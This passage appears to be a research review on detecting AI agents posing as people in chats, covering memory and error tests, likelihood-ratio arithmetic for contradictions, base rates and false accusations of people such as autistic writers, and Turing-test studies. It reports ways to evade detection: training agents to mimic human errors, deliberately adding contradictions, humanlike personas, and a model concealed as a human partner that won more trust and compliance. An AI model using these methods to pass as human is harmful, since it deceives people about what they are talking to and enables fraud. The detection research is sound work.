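The people in this experiment could not look back at the material, but people in a text chat can. If Ruth sends Daniel a phone number and asks for it the next evening, he could be a person who scrolled up and copied it, so a correct answer doesn't show whether he is a person or an agent. A memory test separates people from agents only if the material disappears, as it does in a spoken conversation or on a web page that controls what the visitor sees.

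An obvious defense is to tell the agent to perform like a person. Wang and colleagues tried this with two prompts. One asked the model to imitate a participant in a psychology experiment, and the other also said that people have limited memory and make mistakes. They measured how human the results were as 1 − W₁, where W₁ is the distance between the distributions of people's and the model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every person repeated 7 digits and every model repeated the maximum of 20, W₁ would be 13/20 = 0.65 and 1 − W₁ would be 0.35.

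The imitation prompt had no effect on the digit task in any model. The reminder about limited memory helped a few models, one of them by 0.55. On the task about who lives where, both prompts made GPT-5.4 less like people, by 0.13. Story retelling was the only task in which such instructions helped most models. GPT-5.4 became more like people on two tasks when first given the complete records of five real participants in the same task, but records from a different memory task did not help.

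Wang and colleagues had more success by limiting what the model could use. Their agent, Compactor, reads the material, writes at most four short notes and answers from those alone. The limit of four follows a common estimate of how many items people can hold in mind. On the digit task, Compactor made one small model's scores more human by 0.61, and it helped with several other tests of short-term memory. It made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about a Wikipedia passage, presumably because four good notes were enough to answer them.

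### The wrong mistakes

Even an agent that makes as many mistakes as a person tends to make different ones. When people got a string of digits wrong in Wang and colleagues' test, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models given the reminder about limited memory. These models typically repeated the whole string with one digit changed in the middle, such as 67268827499 for 67260827499. Compactor instead cut the string short. Human errors also came in runs, because people lost their place. After one wrong digit, the next was wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for Compactor.

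*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) found the same mismatch in memory for statements. Some agents with restricted memories were as accurate overall as people, and repetition and interfering information affected their memory about as strongly, but they got different items wrong. The paper sums up the difference as "Models forget; humans misremember." People endorsed plausible statements that were false, so they did badly on questions where none of the options was true. Some of these agents dropped information at random, which does not produce that kind of error.

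Ruth could use this with Daniel. If she asks whether it was Owen who kept spaniels, a person who half remembers the greyhounds might well agree, while an agent without the fact is more likely to have no basis for an answer. But one exchange would prove very little, since agents can also politely accept a false suggestion.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tested how well such differences separate people from agents. They collected 30 tasks that each take less than a minute, most of them from cognitive psychology. They recorded each participant's final score and features of how the participant reached it. When the task was to remember a string of digits, for example, these features included how quickly accuracy fell as the string got longer, how often digits swapped places and whether the first and last digits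 were remembered better than the middle ones. They analyzed 97 people and 150 agent runs, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all using the same web pages.

On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier that saw only those scores averaged 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while one that saw the other features averaged 0.88. On the 17 tasks where performance differed, the two classifiers averaged 0.80 and 0.87. Each classifier was trained and tested on runs from the same three agents, which is easier than recognizing a new model. Dgani and colleagues' survey questions did better on models new to the classifier, even when cut from eleven to the three most useful. Three of the four people who wrote *Process Matters More Than Output* work for Proof of Human, a company that may benefit from such tests.

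### Agents in a web browser

Superhuman memory also depends on how the agent receives the material. In *Simulating Human Memory*, the models read everything as text. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take ten behavioral experiments through an ordinary web browser, using screenshots, clicks and typing. Four inexpensive models took each experiment ten times.

In the recall experiment, the agent studies 16 pairs of items and then types the missing half of each pair. People reliably remember a pair better when its two halves are similar, and they remember pairs from the start of the list better than those from the middle. The agents did better than chance in 19 of the 31 sessions with enough data, but they remembered similar pairs better in only 1 of 30 sessions and early pairs better in only 2 of 30. An agent that remembers everything, or almost nothing, will show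 neither pattern.

In the recognition experiment, the agent studies 50 pictures and then decides which of 100 pictures it has seen. People are very good at this. Agents did no better than chance in any of the 25 sessions that could be scored. The software that passes screenshots to the model may partly cause this weakness, and the weakness may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed every expected human pattern in its single run on this task, though it did poorly on recall.

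*CogArena* doesn't report how accurately these patterns would separate agents from people. No people took its versions of the experiments, so its comparisons rely on earlier published studies. Its results do give a reason to choose questions carefully. Fernandez and colleagues distinguish capacities, where the human pattern is also the best way to do the task, from biases and preferences, where it isn't. The agents reproduced the capacities in 31% of the cases that could be scored and the biases and preferences in 66%. For example, every agent session with enough data preferred to save the larger group in moral dilemmas, so asking whether a respondent shares that preference will not expose an agent. This doesn't conflict with Dgani and colleagues' success with questions about biases, because *CogArena* checks only whether an agent leans the same way as people, while their classifier used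 the exact answers to several questions at once.

The agents also differed from people in response time, taking up to about twelve times as long, mostly because the model had to process a screenshot before every action. Unlike people, they rarely slowed down on the harder items within a task, showing the expected patterns in 30 of 217 cases. Using a faster model can hide the overall delay, but imitating the slowdown would require information about which items people find hard.

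### Training an agent to err like a person

Rmus and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test. Instead of instructing an agent to behave like a person, they trained open-weight models to do so on three of the tasks, which involve choosing among risky decks of cards, working out a sorting rule that changes without warning, and deciding when to stop gathering information. One method trained the model to predict each choice that a person made. The other added a penalty for differing from people in the overall pattern of choices:

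L = L_choice + λ Σₖ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

L_choice is the error in predicting individual choices. For each feature k, fₖ is the model's value, μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation among people, and wₖ is the feature's weight. λ scales the whole penalty. Suppose people choose the same deck twice in a row 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that does so 50% of the time is two standard deviations away, so that feature adds 4wₖ to the penalty before λ scales it.

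The researchers then measured how often a classifier judged a run more likely to be human than not. GPT-5 passed 7.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The table compares them with the trained models, averaged over five sizes, and with Centaur, which other researchers trained on more than 10 million human decisions.

| Model | Features used in training | Other features of the same task | A different task |
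|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Trained on individual choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Also trained on overall patterns | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Centaur had no training on these features, so the first two columns show its results on the same two sets of features. The largest model trained on overall patterns passed 90.5% of the time, so an imitator trained on exactly what the test measures can nearly always pass. On a task it had not trained for, that model did little better than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues saw the same limit when they showed GPT-5.4 the records of real participants. The records helped only if they came from the task being tested.

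None of the three tasks that Rmus and colleagues used for training measures recall, so their experiment does not show whether an agent could learn to forget as people do. Until someone tests this, a tester's best protection is to keep changing the task.

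## How much does a contradiction prove?

People and AI agents both contradict themselves now and then, so one contradiction can't prove that a speaker is an AI. It can still change the odds, and observers can calculate by how much if they know how often each kind of speaker contradicts itself.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose an observer has a transcript x and must decide whether a person or an agent produced one side of it. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a person would have produced that transcript, and P_A(x) the probability that an agent would. Schnell gives the observer every advantage, assuming that people and agents are equally common and that the observer knows both probabilities exactly. The best strategy is then to name whichever source is more likely to have produced x. This goes wrong when the less likely source produced it, which contributes ½ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))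 to the average error. Adding up all possible transcripts gives the smallest error anyone can achieve:

R = ½ Σₓ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. Total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

TV = ½ Σₓ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

It is 0 when people and agents behave identically and 1 when no transcript could come from both. The smaller of two numbers equals half of their sum minus half of the difference between them, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the overlap is 1 − TV. Therefore:

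R = ½ (1 − TV)

Suppose a detector sees a single answer and records only whether it contradicts an earlier one. In PICon, the automated interrogation by Kim and colleagues, people contradicted themselves in about 6% of turns and Character.ai agents in about 25%. The overlap is 0.06 + 0.75 = 0.81, so the total variation distance is 0.19 and the smallest possible error is 40.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepPersona agents contradicted themselves in 2% of turns, which leaves an error of 48%. Better software can't reduce these errors using this observation alone.

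Real judges may fall well short of the limit. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish the information a text contains from the information a judge extracts. In two rounds of experiments, more than 3,800 people compared pairs of short answers about a story, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. A simple classifier that used features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. People asked to pick out the human answer did only slightly better than chance, while GPT-5 did far better on the same task.

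### Choosing the next question

The limit depends on the evidence, which an interrogator partly controls. Any strategy for choosing questions produces one distribution of transcripts for people and another for agents. Schnell defines the best strategy as the one that maximizes the total variation distance between them. A fixed questionnaire is a strategy that ignores the answers, so the freedom to adapt can't make the best interrogation worse and may make it better. For example, Ruth can ask Daniel how old he was when Ellie was born, while somebody reading two weeks of his small talk has to hope that he happened to mention his age twice.

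Much of the advantage may come from asking the right kind of question rather than from adapting to each answer. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) analyzes a tester who must decide which of two known sources is answering. In the long run, repeating the most informative kind of question reduces errors as fast as any adaptive strategy. With three or more possible sources, such as a person and two kinds of agent, adapting can reduce errors faster.

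Extra questions help only if the tester is capable enough to use them. Mitropolsky and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 decide whether it was talking to a copy of itself or to Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it. Claude was right 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much weaker model, did no better with extra turns when it had to tell a copy of itself from Gemini's imitation.

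Among people, live questioners also did better than readers. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people who had questioned a person or a chatbot were right 64.8% of the time, while others who only read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. The questioners came from social media and the readers were students, so the difference may not be entirely due to the questioning. Longer transcripts don't reliably help readers. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length on whether people could identify a human discussion thread.

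### Adding up the evidence

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the speaker is an AI than if the speaker is a person. If the speaker is either an average person or a Character.ai agent, a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.06, or about 4.2. An answer without a contradiction has a ratio of 0.75/0.94, or about 0.8, which is slight evidence of a person.

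If the turns are independent, the observer can multiply the ratios together, or add their logarithms. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, a contradiction adds 1.43 and a consistent answer subtracts 0.23, so about six consistent answers cancel one contradiction. When the speaker really is a Character.ai agent, the average gain per turn is:

0.25 × 1.43 − 0.75 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19 nats

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so reaching them takes about 25 turns. (The total variation distance for one turn is also 0.19, but that is a coincidence.)

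Individual conversations vary a lot around this average. In 25 turns, six contradictions give odds of 72 to 1 and seven give 374 to 1, but an agent with a 25% rate produces seven or more only 44% of the time. A tester therefore does better to stop when the evidence is strong enough than after a fixed number of questions. Nitinawarat and colleagues describe the classic version, Abraham Wald's sequential test, in which the tester continues until the likelihood ratio crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Among tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average.

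Against DeepPersona, a contradiction points to a person, with a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.06, or one third. Each consistent answer is evidence of an agent, but with a ratio of only 1.04. The average gain is 0.019 nats a turn, so reaching 100 to 1 takes about 244 turns. Kim and colleagues estimate that 50 turns take a person 40 to 60 minutes, so the interview would last three to five hours.

The same rates determine the smallest possible error after any number of independent answers. The last row is the number of answers in which a PICon interview can reveal a contradiction.

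| Answers | Person or Character.ai | Person or DeepPersona |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 48% |
| 25 | 8% | 30% |
| 49 | 2.5% | 23% |

If an agent contradicted itself exactly as often as people do, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and the error would stay at 50% however long the conversation lasted. In principle, any difference is enough to tell them apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the total variation distance approaches 1 with more independent samples from the same source. The number of samples required grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample, so halving δ can quadruple the number required.

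A tester would identify a DeepPersona agent faster by counting dodged questions instead of contradictions. DeepPersona's agents gave substantive answers to 62% of questions, compared with 86% for people. That difference yields about 0.18 nats of evidence a turn, enough to reach 100 to 1 in about 26 turns instead of 244. But strangers in an ordinary chat probably dodge more questions than PICon's paid participants did, which would shrink the difference between agents and people.

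### How common agents are

A likelihood ratio shows how far to move from a starting point. The starting point is the base rate, the share of AI agents among the accounts in question:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 1% of accounts are agents, the odds that a given account is an agent are 1 to 99 before any evidence. The table gives the probability that it is an agent after evidence of two different strengths.

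| Evidence | 1% of accounts are agents | 50% of accounts are agents |
|---|---|---|
| One contradiction (4.2 to 1) | 4% | 81% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 99% |

If the base rate of agents is 1%, evidence that favors an agent by 100 to 1 only makes the odds about even. To be 99% sure, the observer needs evidence of about 9,800 to 1, which takes about 49 turns with Character.ai.

Schnell makes the same point with counts. If a detector flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, then among 10,000 essays of which 1% are by AI, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. If half the essays are by AI, 95% are correct. A 25-question test against Character.ai does slightly worse. At the best threshold, four or more contradictions, it catches about 90% of agents and wrongly flags 6% of people, so 13% of its alarms are correct if 1% of those tested are agents,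 and 94% if half are.

People tend to overlook base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often give the 80% figure instead. Criminal justice has a similar problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and finds a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for violent offenses, close to that of one Character.ai contradiction. Where 17.3% of defendants go on to reoffend violently, 47% of the tool's warnings are correct. If only 2% did, 8% of the warnings would be correct.

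Observers seldom know the base rate of AI accounts, which can differ greatly between websites. A careful observer would therefore check whether the conclusion stays the same across several plausible base rates.

### What a false accusation costs

The right threshold also depends on the consequences. If wrongly accusing a person does 20 times as much harm as missing an agent, the observer should accuse only when the odds exceed 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. At a base rate of 1%, that requires evidence of about 2,000 to 1, or about 41 turns against Character.ai. Ruth could reasonably stop confiding in Daniel on much weaker evidence, but a platform that deletes accounts or a university that punishes students needs stronger evidence.

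The same people can also face false accusations repeatedly. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that AI detectors wrongly flagged autistic writers more often than other writers. It warns of damage to students' careers and mental health, in a group that already has very high unemployment.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains why better software can't remove this problem when the detector sees one text and knows nothing about its writer. Suppose that a tenth of students write so much like an AI model that the total variation distance between their essays and the model's is at most 0.05. Any detector's chance of flagging the two kinds of essay can then differ by at most 5 percentage points. If it flags 80% of AI essays, it must flag at least 75% of these students' own work. Among 10,000 honest students, 1,000 would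 write this way, and at least 750 of them would be falsely accused. If the university instead limited every student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose the figures for illustration, but the trade-off holds for any detector of this kind.

### When answers depend on one another

The count of 25 turns assumes that each answer is independent evidence, but one slip can produce several contradictions. Suppose Daniel types his birth year as 1958 instead of 1985, and it later conflicts with his age, the year he left school, his wedding date and Ellie's birth year. An observer who counts each conflict separately multiplies together four factors of 4.2 and gets about 300 to 1. But all four conflicts come from one mistake, which a person could easily make, so the evidence is nearer 4 to 1.

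Weaker dependence also reduces how much evidence the answers provide. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n observations are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones if each pair has correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.1, 25 answers are worth about seven independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than ten. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise find that a detector needs more text when samples are dependent.

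One remedy is to discount the evidence. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that questions agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to uncover hidden aims such as covert advertising. The system estimates the probability of each aim from the agent's post, then asks up to three questions. After each answer it updates the probabilities according to how well each aim explains the answer, and it stops once it has enough evidence. Because all the answers come from one agent, it gives them less weight than it would give independent evidence. An observer of Daniel who halved the weight of each answer would need 50 turns instead of 25.

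A better remedy is to measure the dependence, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did for two AI-text detectors. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But they tended to miss the same AI-written passages, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.27 on two test sets. Two passes are therefore weaker evidence that a text is human than they would be if the misses were independent. Contradictions and dodged questions may also be dependent, so an observer who combines them could overestimate the evidence.

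### When speakers differ from the average

The example also uses the average contradiction rate for every person. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, people's contradiction rate averaged 6% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, although part of that spread is chance, since each person answered only 50 questions. If someone's own rate is above about 14%, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, each further question on average makes them look more like the Character.ai agent, so a longer interview makes a false accusation more likely.

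The comparison with DeepPersona is misleading for careful people. If a person contradicts themselves in fewer than about 3.7% of answers, the evidence that they are an agent will gradually grow, and that rate is less than half a standard deviation below the average.

An observer also usually doesn't know what kind of agent to expect. The next table gives the likelihood ratio after 25 answers for each of the two kinds of agent, and for an agent equally likely to be either. Ratios above 1 favor an agent.

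| Contradictions | Character.ai | DeepPersona | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 374 | 0.001 | 187 |

If the agent could be of either kind, a few contradictions suggest a person, while none or a great many suggest an agent. Only a high count is strong evidence. Nitinawarat and colleagues found that adapting the test can help in this situation, since early answers may show which kind of agent to test for. An agent of a third kind could still fool the observer. Al-Lawati and colleagues' system matches an unfamiliar motive to the closest one on its list, and an unfamiliar agent could likewise be classified as a person.

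### When the operator adjusts the rate

An operator who knows the test can change the agent's error rate. If Daniel contradicted himself in 2% of his messages, like a DeepPersona agent, his operator could match the human average by having him add a deliberate contradiction to about one message in 25. The match needn't be exact, since it would take about 4,900 turns to expose an agent with a rate of 5% at odds of 100 to 1. Lowering a rate that is too high is harder, because the operator has to check each draft against what the agent has already written, but software can do much of that.

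An agent that contradicts itself as often as people do can still make different kinds of contradictions. PICon counts a muddled date and a birth year that moves by decades as one contradiction each, yet the second is probably far rarer in people. Suppose, for illustration, that a person changes their birth year by decades once in 10,000 answers and an agent does so once in 100. A single instance would then favor an agent by 100 to 1, as much evidence as 25 turns of counting ordinary contradictions. Adding small slips wouldn't hide such an error, so the operator would have to prevent it separately.

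## Do human judges catch machines by their inconsistencies?

An observer needs dozens of answers before a count of contradictions means much. Most people talking to a stranger don't count contradictions, and Turing tests show what they rely on instead. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to decide which is which. Researchers running this test with language models have recorded what judges asked and why they decided as they did, and these records can be used to check how often inconsistencies played a part.

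### The standard test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants from the research platform Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a witness answering an interrogator's questions. Interrogators chatted with a human witness and an AI witness side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human and explained why.

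The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognize a weak machine. In a basic prompt, they told each language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it recent news and the instructions that human witnesses had seen. For some games, they added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen it after trying five prompts on seven models.

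The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human. If interrogators guessed at random, the win rate would be 50%.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
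| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators did worse than chance at identifying GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and allowed the model to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

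Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can have a win rate above 50% because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a well-chosen character can fit that idea better than a real stranger does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

### What the interrogators asked

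Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' tactics into categories, and a single game could fall into several. In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk about daily activities or personal details such as a job. In 50%, they asked about opinions, emotions, humor or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, tested its awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

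Witnesses who make small talk about a job may later contradict what they said, but the interrogator has to return to the subject to notice. Interrogators had little time to do this because the median conversation had eight messages, so a typical witness wrote about four.

Interrogators were right most often when they wrote something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to make a model disregard its instructions. Few of them did either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics work or whether skilled interrogators happen to use them. A jailbreak may work because it targets the persona directly, so the interrogator does not have to wait for the model to slip out of character.

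Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of text about falling in love and can easily write about it.

Interrogators mostly gave reasons about the witness's manner. They cited linguistic style, such as a typo, in 27% of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many said only that they could tell. The most accurate verdicts were based on how directly the witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. One interrogator chose a witness because its error made it feel more human.

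Interrogators therefore took errors as a sign that a witness was human, and in these games they were often right. Machines can exploit this inference, and Bergen attributes the models' success partly to their making mistakes as people do. Even ELIZA won some games because interrogators thought an AI would not be so sarcastic or rude.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every AI witness. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with the human witness, such as campus lunch spots and the latest slang. An agent can fail questions about these without contradicting itself, because the interrogator already knows the answers. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference to accuracy in either group.

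### Consistency as a clue in the Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish and classified every judgment by its main basis. One of the categories was coherence across the exchange. The 36 people who completed the test in May 2026 each acted as both judge and respondent. A judge wrote a question, and the software sent it to another participant and to GPT-5.2, then displayed both answers together. The judge chose the answer they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict.

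Segersven and Henttonen scored the judges with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A choice counted as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. The ratio is the number of right choices minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so it is 1 when every choice is right and 0 when right and wrong choices balance. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which gives 1/36, or 0.03. Over all 178 rounds, the ratio was −0.02.

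The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. With only 36 games, the result does not rule out some skill. The margin of error on the final ratio runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, and at the top of that range judges would have been right about two thirds of the time.

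| Main basis of the judgment | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed abilities and limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and sensory experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Coherence, consistency or other information from earlier in the exchange | 9 | −0.11 |

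Six judges relied on the earlier exchange, in nine rounds altogether. Their ratio of −0.11 means they made one more wrong choice than right ones, which is far too little evidence to show that the method fails. The categories are also uncertain, because the two researchers initially classified 39% of the rounds differently. They also recorded only the main basis of each judgment, so some judges may have noticed an inconsistency without relying on it.

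Language misled the judges most. In 23 rounds, a judge treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. The judge was right in only 2 of them, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, because GPT-5.2 was usually the one writing colloquially. In earlier games in which people imitated members of another social group, language had been the most reliable clue. The judges seem to have known their own language well but underestimated how well a model could write it.

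GPT-5.2 also had instructions to be inconsistent. Segersven and Henttonen had asked the model to write its own role prompt, which called for forgetting details, shifting its point of view slightly, answering evasively and making occasional inconsistent remarks. If a judge noticed a small contradiction, GPT-5.2 might have been following that prompt. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer and had it write about as much, which removed answer length as a clue.

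The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than Jones and Bergen's. But the judges asked only five questions on average, so the model had about four chances to contradict an earlier answer. It also received the previous dialogue with every question, so the extra time did not make its earlier answers harder to remember.

Different questions might expose more. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers. The language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. An interrogator could notice this weakness in a single answer.

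### Longer conversations

If inconsistencies revealed agents, judges should do better with more time. The evidence that they do is mixed, and most of it is not about contradictions.

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators did slightly better in games that lasted longer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The improvement was statistically significant only in the games with Llama. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

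GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games, but the number of messages made no difference to judges' accuracy. In the five-minute games against Prolific workers, Llama had won 65% and ELIZA 27%. Those declines hint that the extra time helped the judges a little, though Llama's could be chance, and both language models still won more than half their games.

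Reading a longer exchange did not help much either. *The Collective Turing Test* showed 203 people pairs of discussion threads on the same topic, one from Reddit and one generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. They identified the human thread 61% of the time (66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama).

The data did not support the researchers' prediction, made before data collection, that longer threads would be easier to judge because they give readers more chances to spot inconsistencies. Accuracy appeared to rise up to eight comments and then fall almost to chance at 16, perhaps because readers got tired, but only the result at eight comments differed significantly from that for a single comment. Contradictions may also have been scarce because each thread simulated a conversation among several users, which gave each user fewer chances to contradict themselves.

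The researchers asked participants which clues they had used and analyzed the replies of the 58 most accurate. Of these replies, 82.5% mentioned style, such as tone, formality or excessive politeness. About half mentioned content, mostly too much agreement, too much explanation or a lack of personal stories. The categories that the researchers drew up from the replies do not include self-contradiction.

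The strongest evidence that longer conversations help judges spot machines comes from older models. *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) gave models 100 turns of a real person's chat history to imitate. Each model then wrote 100 more turns by itself, playing both sides, so that volunteers didn't have to hold a very long conversation. After that, it chatted with a real person for ten turns. Finally, 236 volunteers compared these conversations with ones between two people and tried to pick out the machine. The table shows how often the volunteers failed to do so.

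| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns, 100 of them simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 23% | 1% |

The steep fall probably has little to do with contradictions, because the judges read only the last ten turns and could not have noticed a conflict with anything earlier. They saw a change in style. After 110 strictly alternating turns, Claude's messages were on average about 17 words longer than those of the person it was imitating, compared with 2 words longer after three turns. Most judges remarked that long messages felt mechanical, and Qwen also overused emojis.

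This is the kind of persona drift that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured with fictional characters. Wu and colleagues' method may exaggerate it, since a model that reads 100 turns it wrote itself is likely to copy their faults, and no real person was there to steer the conversation back. The models are also more than two years old. Still, the experiment suggests that a judge who joins late may recognize a machine by its style without knowing what was said earlier.

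An experiment described in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Ruth's situation. For seven days, 22 participants chatted with two partners. The researchers told them that both were people, but one was a language model set up to imitate human texting habits. By the end, participants trusted the model significantly more than the human partner, and they complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

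Gressel and colleagues designed the study to measure trust, as part of research into online fraud, so it was not a Turing test and has no detection rate. Still, a forgetful agent would have had many chances to annoy its partner in a week of messages. If the agent did forget things, it did not lose the participants' trust. Gressel and colleagues describe the study as the first of a concealed relationship with a language model lasting this long, so there is little to compare it with.

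### Models as judges

A language model can process a transcript as many times as needed, so it might detect inconsistencies that people miss. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverse Turing Bench* on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, leaving out the shortest. For each pair, the model had to pick the conversation with the human witness. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the model and for the people who originally asked the questions.

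| Judge | All pairs | AI witness without persona | AI witness with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The strongest language models were better than the interrogators at telling people from machines, even though the models could not ask questions. But the persona prompt that fooled people also fooled the models much of the time. Weaker models were no better than people, and GPT-4 was right only 48% of the time.

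GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was the most accurate, at 89%. It measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, and its accuracy held up when the witness had a persona. It identified ELIZA, whose wording does not resemble a modern model's, in only 59% of pairs, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. These results suggest that the persona disguised the apparent personality, but the witness's wording still showed traces of a machine.

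Having two conversations to compare makes the task easier. When GPTZero had to label a single conversation, it was right 77% of the time. Anyone in Ruth's position faces this harder task, because they have only the conversation with Daniel and no matching human conversation to compare it with.

Longer conversations did not make the judges steadily more accurate here either, though Hager and colleagues warn that the longest ones were few and may have differed in other ways. The judges also had two advantages they might lack elsewhere. They were newer than the witnesses, so their training data may have included text the witnesses wrote. The interrogators had been trying to expose a machine, so their questions may have drawn out more evidence than an ordinary chat would.

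Small models are poor judges even of live conversations. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 agents into anonymous three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone, including the agents, who the humans were. People's accuracy was 0.72 and the agents' was 0.47. The agents ran on open-weight models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, well below the best models in the Inverse Turing Bench. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes, and both differences would have helped the human judges.

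### Too rare to notice, or seldom sought?

Judges may make little use of inconsistencies because a short conversation contains too few of them, or because the judges are not looking for them. We can roughly estimate how many there were to find from the contradiction rates in PICon (6% of answers for people, 2% for DeepPersona agents and 25% for Character.ai agents). A witness who writes four messages has three chances to contradict an earlier one, and a witness who writes 11, as in the 15-minute games, has ten.

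| Speaker | At least one contradiction in 5 minutes | At least one in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 17% | 46% |
| DeepPersona agent | 6% | 18% |
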